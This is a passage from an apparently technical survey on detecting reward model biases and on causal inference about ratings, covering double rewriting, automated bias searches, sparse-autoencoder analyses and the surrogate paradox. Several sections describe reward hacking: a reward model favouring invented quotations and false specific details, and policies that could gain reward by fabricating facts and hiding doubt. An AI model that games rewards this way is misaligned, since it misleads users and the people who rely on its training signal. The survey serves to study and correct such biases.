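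In the test with film reviews, the researchers gradually added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. The estimates from logged reviews and from single rewrites moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They then measured several leading reward models. Comparing existing answers gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, so Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct another model's biases, including a bias toward length. By the double-rewrite estimate, NCSOFT's model had improved less than it first appeared to, and it may have begun to penalize complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

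### An automated search for biases

Double rewriting can test an attribute only after someone has thought of it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose the attributes. They call an attribute A a bias if

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

R(A) is attribute A's average effect on the reward. J(A) is how often a stronger language model, the judge, prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues also tested and which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

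The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for medical advice, and had language models generate user prompts for each. The search then runs separately on every topic:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt with their rewards, and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Merging similar proposals leaves 64.
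2. A rewriter edits a sample of answers to add each attribute, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions.
3. The search keeps the attributes with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
4. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2.

After five rounds, the researchers validated at most ten of the 320 attributes on new prompts, with three rewriters from different companies. Using several rewriters makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits produce the result. They then removed duplicates and anything that did not seem undesirable to people, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The final test was on prompts not used before and required significant effects with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

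The candidates included ending answers about Python with "Hope this helps!" and claiming to have searched for information. The one that most surprised the researchers was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it indirectly, after a typo in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
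| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so this is an unexercised pathway. Four other candidates were also missing from the sample. Edits can add features that the log lacks, but only if someone or something proposes them.

More worryingly, the search found that on questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model favored answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, a user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction only online. The original answer said that it could not provide this information, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote an attribute by hand for specific invented details that are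 false but not obviously so. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result only 15.6 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a prediction that about 93 percent of raters would prefer the version with the false details. The same reward model had given lower rewards to correct answers that hedged, so a policy trained on it could increase its reward both by inventing details and by not admitting doubt.

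Most of the original answers lacked the attribute in question, so the researchers saved money by comparing each rewrite with the original. Any other change that all three rewriters tended to make would therefore affect the results, which is the problem double rewriting was meant to fix. Such a change would produce a false bias only if it raised the reward and lowered the judge's opinion of the answer. Correcting typos, for example, should raise both.

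Biases can also depend on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favored only bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. That preference may be justified for how-to guides, but an average over all prompts can hide it.

### What the search can miss

The researchers planted biases to see which ones their method might overlook. They chose three attributes that a simple text search can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. When a response had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. The test covered only the first step, in which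 a language model proposes attributes.

The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was far larger than the bonus, which suggests that its proposals do not depend strictly on the scores. It may propose "starts with an affirmative phrase" because this is a familiar way for answers to differ. Detection depended heavily on the share of answers with the attribute. It worked best when a substantial share had it and a substantial share did not, so the first step would probably have missed goblins while they were still rare. There were only ten trials per setting, so the rates are imprecise.

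Later rounds can reach rarer attributes, as they did with triple spaces. With the total number of attributes held at 320, five rounds of search gave better results than three, and three better than one, but the researchers ran each version only once. They also tested only one reward model in full. Finding no biases on 13 topics does not show that the model has none there.

### Adding and removing a behavior

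In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the explainer, to name behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one of two answers to the same prompt higher. Each proposed behavior has to pass two checks. Adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's reward. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose behaviors that pass both checks.

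The second check partly protects against changes the rewriter makes beyond the requested edit. A rewriter that always corrects typos, for example, tends to raise the reward in both edits, which makes the first check easier to pass but the second harder.

In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the same point to the end of the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. The behavior, answering directly before giving context, passed both checks. Since this behavior is good to reward, passing both checks does not show that a behavior is a bias.

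He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three proposed behaviors per pair. They compared it with GPT-4o and with an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The table shows how many of the proposals passed both checks, using the best of three explainers for each reward model:

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
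| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of the proposals would pass. The explainer does much better, but more than half of its explanations still fail at least one check. The checks are also lenient, since a change of any size in the right direction passes.

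To find biases in RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers explained 50 pairs and kept only behaviors that passed both checks and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human label. GPT-5.5 then combined these into six mechanisms:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using more formal or technical language
- repeating details the user has already given
- adding related applications nobody asked about
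- using more assertive wording
- giving precise statements of uncertainty

The last one could include a forecast with an added, made-up "80–90% confidence". However, disagreement over a pair does not show that people objected to the behavior, since someone may have chosen the other answer because it was correct and still have liked the formal language in this one. A mechanism on this list could therefore be a rater bias as well as a correlated cue.

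The researchers looked for biases in each reward model and tested whether this helped to correct them. They added the behaviors they had found to rejected answers, mixed these new comparisons with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained the reward model further. A control model received the same total amount of ordinary data. RewardHackBench measures how well a reward model resists several kinds of reward hacking:

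| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Training on ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement in every case. Finding the biases and targeting them added about 3 of the 7.6 points for FsfairX and less than half a point for the newer Skywork model. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a more general test, changed by less than two points for each model, so the targeted training did little damage elsewhere.

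### The judge as a stand-in for the outcome

These experiments are good evidence about the arrow from a feature to R, and the main remaining doubt is whether the edit changed something else. They do not measure whether the feature affects V. The search by Wang and colleagues uses the judge's preference as a substitute for that measurement. The study by He and colleagues uses existing human labels to select the biases and GPT-4o to confirm that the chosen answer in each new comparison is still the better one.

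Language models used as judges have biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to create 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. When one version agreed excessively with the user, people preferred it about half of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. An automated search with one of these judges would not have counted such agreement as a bias, however much reward it earned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may do better. Wang and colleagues checked the final candidates themselves and published sample pairs, but this could only remove false alarms, not recover a bias that the judge had already approved.

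Suppose the search runs on answers to computer questions, and we also know how each feature affects the share of problems solved:

| Feature added | Reward | Judge | Problems solved | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | rises | dislikes it | no change | bias found |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | rises | likes it | fewer | bias missed |
| Basic steps the judge finds unnecessary | rises | dislikes it | more | false alarm |
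| A command that turns off backups | no change | dislikes it | fewer | harm missed |

A better judge would correct the second and third rows but not the fourth, because a feature counts as a bias only if it raises the reward. This kind of search therefore misses unscored effects, unless the researchers also look for features that lower the judge's rating without changing the reward.

Replacing the judge with human raters would separate correlated cues from rater biases, but it would not show whether a feature helps users. In the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time. But the models chose responses that agreed with the user about as often as people did, so comparing them with people would give little reason to suspect a problem with that preference. To find such a problem, the company in the computer example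 could randomly give each user one of the two versions and record whether it solved the user's problem.

### Searching inside the reward model

A search that begins with written descriptions can find only what a language model thinks to describe. Another source of candidates is the reward model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to express an internal representation h as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

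h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i within the model, and each zᵢ is that feature's activity. Training keeps most of the z values at zero, in the hope that each active feature will correspond to something a person can recognize. If the last layer computes the score as w · h, feature i contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ), so a feature with zᵢ = 3 and w · dᵢ = 0.4 adds 1.2 points. *IR³* (2026) uses the sum of these contributions to break down the reward by feature, which shows what produced a score but not whether the score was deserved. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses such features to recognize unstable preferences.

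*Causal Reward Adjustment* uses mathematics to supply that missing information. It studies reward models that score each step of a solution, and calls a step reward hacking if it is wrong but scores highly. One such step required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5, and received a score of 0.973. The method selects the features whose activity differs most clearly between reward-hacking steps and all other steps. It then recomputes each score with the selected features set to a range of values, and averages the results according to how common each value is, so that a step no longer gains anything from having those features.

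Using the adjusted scores to choose between lines of reasoning raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average, while changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The accuracy gain matters more because a correct answer is close to the intended outcome and can be checked without a judge.

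Even so, the selection could mistakenly pick out useful features. The reward-hacking group contains only high-scoring steps, while the other group includes low-scoring ones. Any feature that raises the score will tend to be more active in the first group, even if it is usually a sign of good reasoning, such as a clearly stated formula. A fairer comparison would match wrong steps with correct steps that have the same score. This would apply the earlier test of whether behavior predicts the outcome at equal reward to the model's internal features.

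Other methods start from an attribute that someone has already named and look for where the reward model represents it. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. They selected the ten autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero. This raised accuracy on the hardest part of the benchmark RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers. But the search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the original language model and reproduced the reward model's later layers poorly. The search would have missed a preference that arises only in those later layers.

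*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also starts with named attributes, such as length and confidence, and uses rewrites to teach an autoencoder to recognize them. A separate part of the training absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, which serves the same purpose as the second rewrite in RATE. For a new dataset, the method selects attributes to correct by how strongly they influence the scores, so it doesn't need labels showing which answers are better. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on the hardest part of RM-Bench. But strong influence is not evidence of a bias. On a dataset of repair questions where users need long answers, the method might correct for length because the reward model rightly favors longer answers.

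Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raise the reward. Their first attempts were less successful than the search with written descriptions, though they still consider the approach promising. A feature found this way must also be described in words before a rewriter can add it to answers or anyone can test whether it helps users.

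## Hidden confounding and missing overlap

Anyone with access to a reward model can edit an answer and score it again, but users rarely rate both versions. To learn what people respond to, developers mostly have to use ratings of the answers people happened to receive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which developers can infer from these ratings how people would have rated answers they never saw.

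### Three conditions for reading ratings causally

Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice a person would make between responses y and y′ to prompt x, with 1 for y and 0 for y′. Every person has such a choice for every possible text, but the log contains only the choice about the text the person saw. Three conditions together make the log sufficient for estimating the average of the others:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make about that text. This fails if, for example, the interface cuts off long answers, because the person then judges a different text.
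- *No unobserved confounding*: L(x; y, y′) is independent of which texts the person received.
- *Overlap*: every combination of prompt and responses has a positive probability of occurring.

Then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is what people in general would choose, and the right side is what the people who saw these texts chose. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this also gives the difference in reward between the two responses. All three conditions concern approval rather than the outcome, and they are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several environments can sometimes make up for a violation.

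Overlap cannot hold for whole texts, because almost every possible text is missing from the log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require it only among combinations of the features that affect ratings. Even this weaker condition can fail, for instance because complete answers are rarely succinct.

Suppose the newer model in the running example had put bullets in every answer, so the log contained none of its answers without bullets. The adjustment formula needs the approval rate for such answers to predict approval without bullets. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so removing all bullets could leave overall approval anywhere between 20 and 70 percent. A larger log of the same kind would not narrow this range.

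### How a user's aim affects the prompt and the rating

In many products, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, so their aim can influence both the prompt and the rating. Suppose half of the users want to understand their computer and the other half just want it to work again. Whatever the question, the first group chooses a detailed answer over a brief one 90 percent of the time, and the second group does so 30 percent of the time. But the first group writes 80 percent of the "why" questions and 20 percent of the "how do I" questions.

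| Question | Detailed answer chosen, in the log | Detailed answer chosen, if users got questions at random |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" | 78% | 60% |
| "How do I" | 42% | 60% |

The log suggests that the type of question changes people's preference by 36 points, although it changes nobody's preference at all.

This does no harm as long as the same kinds of users keep asking the same kinds of questions, because 78 percent of the people who ask "why" prefer the detailed answer. The reward model fails when the link between users' aims and their questions changes. If the company sells its assistant to repair shops, where technicians ask "why" only to finish the job sooner, 30 percent of them will choose the detailed answer, but the reward model will still predict 78 percent.

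Comparing two answers removes confounding from a user's general generosity, because a user who likes every answer adds the same amount to both scores. It does not remove confounding from differences in taste.

If the log records each user's aim, an analyst can compare users with the same aim. But overlap must then hold within each group, which is harder to achieve. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, one group of raters writes ordinary requests and judges how helpful a model is, while another writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judges how harmless it is. So the log has no judgments of helpfulness on the provocative prompts.

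### Two experiments with shrinking overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested what happens when two aspects of quality are hard to tell apart. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label 15,000 pairs of answers, and hid the scores from the reward model. The training sets differed in how strongly a pair's difference in truthfulness correlated with its difference in instruction-following. They then tested each reward model on new pairs like those in its training set and on shifted pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

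| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the factors conflict | Accuracy, same kind of pairs | Accuracy, shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The second column assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, for which the share is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π at correlation ρ.)

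Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes, so ordinary validation would miss the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Overlap in this experiment was thin but never absent, so a model with unlimited data could still have learned the right weights. Part of the gap between the last two columns exists even without correlation, probably because the rewards are closer together when the two factors conflict.

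The second experiment tested confounding by the rater's objective. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which one set of comparisons is labeled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing objective, so every comparison had both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied the share in which the prompt type matched the rater's objective from 50 to 100 percent. There is no confounding at 50 percent, and at 100 percent the training set has the structure of the original dataset.

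They compared three reward models, all of which receive the rater's objective. The base model simply adds it to the input. The two-headed model computes one internal representation of the text and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also has a second network that tries to predict the objective from the representation. Training minimizes

preference loss − λ · (second network's prediction loss)

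over the reward model, while the second network learns to predict as well as it can. The reward model is thus pushed to discard information about the type of prompt and keep whatever else predicts the ratings. The objective serves as a substitute for the prompt type, which the training data do not include.

Here is the accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judgments of helpfulness on provocative prompts:

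| Prompt type matches objective in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial part adds 2.7 points to the two-headed model at 80 percent and 2.6 at 90 percent, but nothing at 100 percent, where all three models fall below 55 percent. On matched cases, the same three models reach 64.1 to 68.4 percent. The adversarial model can learn from a small share of mismatched comparisons, but no choice of network can make up for their complete absence.

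The method also needs the rater's objective for every comparison, which product logs rarely contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from raters' explanations of their choices or from their earlier interactions. Their reward models were small networks on top of fixed outputs from Llama-3-8B, so the gaps might be larger or smaller in a fully trained reward model.

### A pathway that does not exist

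Hidden causes can also connect approval with the outcome, and this undermines the test of whether behavior predicts the outcome at equal reward. Let F now be a feature that raises approval, unlike the bullets in the running example. Let U be how easy the user's question is, which nobody records and which is independent of F. Suppose that

A = F + U
V = 0.5A + U

Approval contributes to the outcome here because users who like a suggested fix are more likely to try it. F affects V only through approval, so each extra unit of F raises V by 0.5. But U equals A − F, and substituting this gives

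V = 0.5A + (A − F) = 1.5A − F

A regression of V on A and F returns exactly these coefficients, which suggest that F does direct harm and that approval is three times as useful as it really is.

This happens because approval is a collider between F and U. Among answers with an approval of 2, one with F = 2 came from a hard question with U = 0, and its outcome is 1. One with F = 0 came from an easy question with U = 2, and its outcome is 3. So at equal approval, answers with higher F come from harder questions. A developer who removed F because of this regression would lose 0.5 units of outcome for every unit of F removed. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the same point about Prentice's criterion. When a surrogate and an outcome share causes, holding the surrogate fixed in the analysis is not the same as controlling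 it by experiment.

Assigning F at random would not reveal the mistake. In a second possible world, the true mechanism is V = 1.5A − F, so F does direct harm and easy questions help only through approval. Both worlds give identical values of F, A and V, with or without random assignment. The experiment does show the total effect of F on V, which is 0.5 in both worlds. That is enough to decide whether adding F helps users, but not whether it would still help if raters stopped responding to it.

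Recording U would not be enough either. F and U together determine A completely, so no two answers with the same F and U differ in approval, and overlap fails again. Some independent variation in approval would solve this problem.

### The surrogate paradox

In the heart-drug example from Yin and colleagues, the drug improved a surrogate that improves survival, yet it lowered survival. Medical statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Here is a simpler case, in which approval means that the user accepts a suggested fix:

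| Users with | Share | Effect of optimization on approval | Effect of approval on outcome | Effect of optimization on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80% | +1 (from 0 to 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Hard questions | 20% | −1 (from 1 to 0) | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average | | +0.6 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

Multiplying the two average effects predicts a gain of 0.096, but the true average effect is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.08. The prediction is wrong because the surrogate improves where it has little effect on the outcome, as with the heart drug. Multiplying the effects within each group before averaging gives the right answer, but only if the log records which questions are hard.

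If it doesn't, the data still limit the possible effects. Here we treat the outcome as the chance that the problem gets solved, and assume that no problem gets solved unless the user accepts the fix. The developer knows approval and outcomes under the old policy, approval under the new one, and the average effect of approval. The formulas from Yin and colleagues then put the effect of optimization between −0.12 and +0.32, so the developer cannot tell from the data alone whether optimization helps or harms.

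To rule out harm, the average effect of approval must exceed their threshold, which is the smaller of these two quantities:

2 · P(V = 1, A = 1 | old) + P(V = 0, A = 0 | old) = 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.04

P(A = 0 | new) + P(V = 1, A = 1 | old) = 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32

The actual effect is 0.16, half the smaller threshold. Yin and colleagues also prove that no better condition exists for these data, because whenever theirs fails, some process with the paradox would produce the same observations. In one of their examples, a treatment improves the surrogate by 10 points and the surrogate improves the outcome by 20. Two processes fit all the data, and the treatment improves the outcome by 14 points in one and worsens it by 10 in the other.

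Real surrogates may fall far short of the threshold. Yin and colleagues applied the condition to a trial in which 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes received either standard or intensive treatment for high blood pressure. Using figures from other studies, they estimated the effect of normal blood pressure on ten-year survival at 1.35 percentage points. Ruling out harm would have required an effect of 68.8 points, or 92.7 if the treatment could also affect survival in other ways. They recommend collecting data on deaths as well.

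The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs as its example of the surrogate paradox and warns that the usual tests of a surrogate's validity cannot fully exclude it.

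The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

1. Could the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? A command that fixes a problem but turns off backups would do this.
2. Could confounding explain the link between surrogate and outcome, as easy questions partly did in the equations above?
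3. Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it, as in the table of easy and hard questions?

Answering "probably not" to all three questions justifies more confidence, but the answers are judgments. In CAST, the first question seems the most relevant, because the drugs could suppress irregular heartbeats in everyone enrolled. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

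*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a criterion from Wu and colleagues that can be checked against data. The average outcome must rise with the surrogate under at least one of the treatments, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people at every level of the surrogate. In the table, users who approve have an average outcome of 0.6 under the old policy but 0.05 under the new one, so the second condition is not met, which is the correct result. But checking the criterion requires outcome data from the new policy, and a developer who has those data can compare the two policies directly. The criterion is more useful for deciding whether to trust the same surrogate next time.

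An improvement in the average outcome can also hide harm to individuals. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never hurts anyone, and Prentice's criterion holds. The average outcome rises by 3 points, yet 23.5 percent of people end up worse off. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no surrogate that transmits the treatment's whole effect, because the share of people harmed is at most the share whose surrogate gets worse plus the share whom a better surrogate hurts. In the table above, that limit is 20 percent. The guarantee fails for surrogates with as few as three levels, and a learned reward has far more.

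### Randomizing prompts or answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of raters as the gold standard. Random assignment breaks the link between a rater's aim and the question, which would produce the 60 percent column in the example with "why" questions. But raters then judge questions they never had. Someone who rates an answer about another person's printer cannot try the fix, so the company learns nothing about V. The 60 percent is also an average of two groups, neither of which chooses the detailed answer 60 percent of the time.

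A company can instead let users ask their own questions and randomize the answers. A user's aim then doesn't affect which version they see, and the company can record whether the problem gets solved. The result applies only to people who ask such questions, so it would not show how the repair shops would respond. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose pairs of answers that differ in one factor, chosen where the reward model is least certain. This would restore overlap between factors that normally occur together, but it depends on a language model that can change one factor without changing others.

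If the log records many possible confounders, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* recommends double machine learning. One model predicts the feature from the confounders, another predicts the rating from them, and the method then relates the two models' prediction errors. It doesn't correct for hidden confounders, and it still needs overlap. If the newer model always used bullets and the older one never did, the source would predict bullets perfectly, leaving no unexplained variation in bullet use to analyze.

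### Instruments and proxy variables

An *instrument* is a variable that changes the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* suggests randomly assigned response templates, which fix an answer's format independently of its content, as an instrument for the quality of the response. With Z for the template, the estimated effect of quality on approval is

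Cov(Z, A) / Cov(Z, Q)

Suppose a template raises the share of good answers by 20 points. In the running example, good answers receive 50 points more approval, so approval rises by 10 points and the estimate is 10/20 = 0.5, which is correct. If raters also like how the template looks, and this adds 5 points of approval, the estimate becomes 15/20 = 0.75. If the template raises the share of good answers by only 2 points instead of 20, approval rises by 1 point through quality and 5 through appearance, so the estimate is 6/2 = 3, which is impossible for a probability. Random assignment guarantees that the template shares no causes with approval, but not that the template affects approval only through quality. The paper argues for the idea without testing it.

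The equations with F and U have the same weakness. In the first world, F is a valid instrument for approval, and dividing F's effect on V (0.5) by its effect on A (1) gives the correct effect of approval, 0.5. In the second world, the same calculation gives 0.5, but the correct effect is 1.5.

*Proxy variables* are imperfect measurements of a hidden cause. In the running example, when a label for quality was right 80 percent of the time, bullets still predicted 12 points of extra approval among answers with the same label. If the developer knows the error rate, this can be corrected. When a share q of answers is truly good, the label calls 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of them good, so

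q = (share labeled good − 0.2) / 0.6

In the data, 60.8 percent of bulleted answers are labeled good, but after correcting for labeling errors, the share that is actually good is 68 percent. Applying the same correction to approved answers and to answers without bullets shows that good answers are approved 80 percent of the time with or without bullets, so the 12-point difference disappears.

The correction assumes that the label's mistakes are unrelated to bullets or approval once quality is known. A language model used to label quality would violate this assumption if it overrated answers with bullets. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies sampling errors. The divisor falls to 0.1 for a label that is right 55 percent of the time, and to zero for one that is right half the time.

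Developers seldom know the error rate of a proxy. *Proximal causal inference* uses several proxies so that this rate isn't needed. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies it to records of decisions by someone who knew more than the log contains, such as a doctor who noticed symptoms without writing them down. The method recovers the expected reward of a policy that lacks this information, using only recorded states, actions and rewards. It requires certain relationships between the proxies and the hidden variable to be invertible, which corresponds to the nonzero divisor above. For a chat assistant, a user's earlier messages might serve as proxies for the user's aim.

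### Sensitivity analysis

When hidden causes remain, a developer can ask how strong they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the company in the running example wants to predict the effect of making every answer long. In the log, users solved their problem 68 percent of the time after a thumbs up and 28 percent after a thumbs down. Longer answers raise approval from 55 to 65 percent, so if those rates stay the same, the share of problems solved should rise by 4 percentage points.

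The prediction assumes that the two rates stay the same under the new policy. A fall of 4 points in both would cancel the predicted gain. They actually fall to 65 and 21 percent, which cancels it exactly. An analyst could have seen this risk in the log if it recorded the source of each answer. Among answers that received a thumbs up, the newer model's had solved the problem 83 percent of the time and the older model's 42 percent. When the rates differ this much between two policies, a predicted gain of 4 points is not reliable.

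Two recent methods formalize this reasoning for clinical trials. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) uses one study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate. It considers many possible relationships between surrogate and outcome in the new study, each somewhat different from the one in the first study, and estimates the resulting distribution of treatment effects. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses several completed studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one, and applies the method to trials of schizophrenia treatments. For reward models, the completed studies would be earlier policies whose outcomes the company recorded. The method would require several rounds of outcome data, and a newly trained policy might still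 differ more from the earlier ones than they differ from one another.

### Recovering hidden factors from the text

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a method can recover trustworthy features from text. If the developer names a suspicious attribute, the proof requires only two values of that attribute, but the text must determine all the hidden variables, and the distribution of the spurious ones must vary enough with the attribute. The version that compares raters instead requires rewards that are linear in the features and raters who weight the features in sufficiently different ways.

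The researchers tested only the version with a named attribute. On simulated data, the recovered and true features predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. In the next test, the researchers linked the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the better answer in training and weakened that link in testing. Their method's lowest accuracy across the test sets was 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary reward model. On reviews in which positive opinions mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size, the lowest accuracy was 60 percent for their method and 31 percent for the ordinary model. Random scores would get about half of the comparisons right in both tests.

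These results concern causes that leave traces in the text. If two users type the same words with different aims, the text does not determine the aim, so the theorem for named attributes does not apply to the aim.

### Why robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, in a broad class of problems, a reward model must learn causes to stay accurate when conditions change, so it cannot avoid these requirements by learning something else. Their agent makes a decision and receives a utility. A shift is an intervention that changes some variable in the environment, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. If the agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph, and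 all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with error that grows in proportion to the regret, and may miss weak causal links.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent guesses whether an answer solved the user's problem, without seeing the answer. With probability r, experimenters add bullets to every answer, and otherwise they make sure the problem stays unsolved. The agent is told r. In the running example, adding bullets leaves the success rate at 50 percent, so "unsolved" is the best guess for every r below 1. An agent that relied on the logged success rate of 64 percent for bulleted answers would switch to "solved" when r exceeds 0.78. At r = 0.9, guessing "solved" would be right 45 percent of the time, while guessing "unsolved" would be right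 55 percent of the time. The effect implied by the agent's decisions can be calculated from the switching point, and the agent can have low regret across all such mixtures only if that effect is correct.

Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt contains a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data fit several causal structures, no algorithm can guarantee good decisions under every shift. This limit applies to any training objective, including invariant risk minimization, and to a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the prompt type always matches the rater's objective.

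The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. A reward model meets this condition when it predicts ratings of existing answers, but a policy that changes what users ask next does not. The theorem also requires robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment, which is more than most developers need. A reward model that only has to withstand changes in answer length can be wrong about many other causes.

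The theorem guarantees a causal model of only the variables that influence the utility. For a reward model whose utility comes from predicting approval, these include quality, length and approval. In the running example, V influences none of them. A reward model could therefore predict ratings perfectly under every shift and still provide no information about how quality or length affects the number of problems solved.

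## What optimization and deployment reveal

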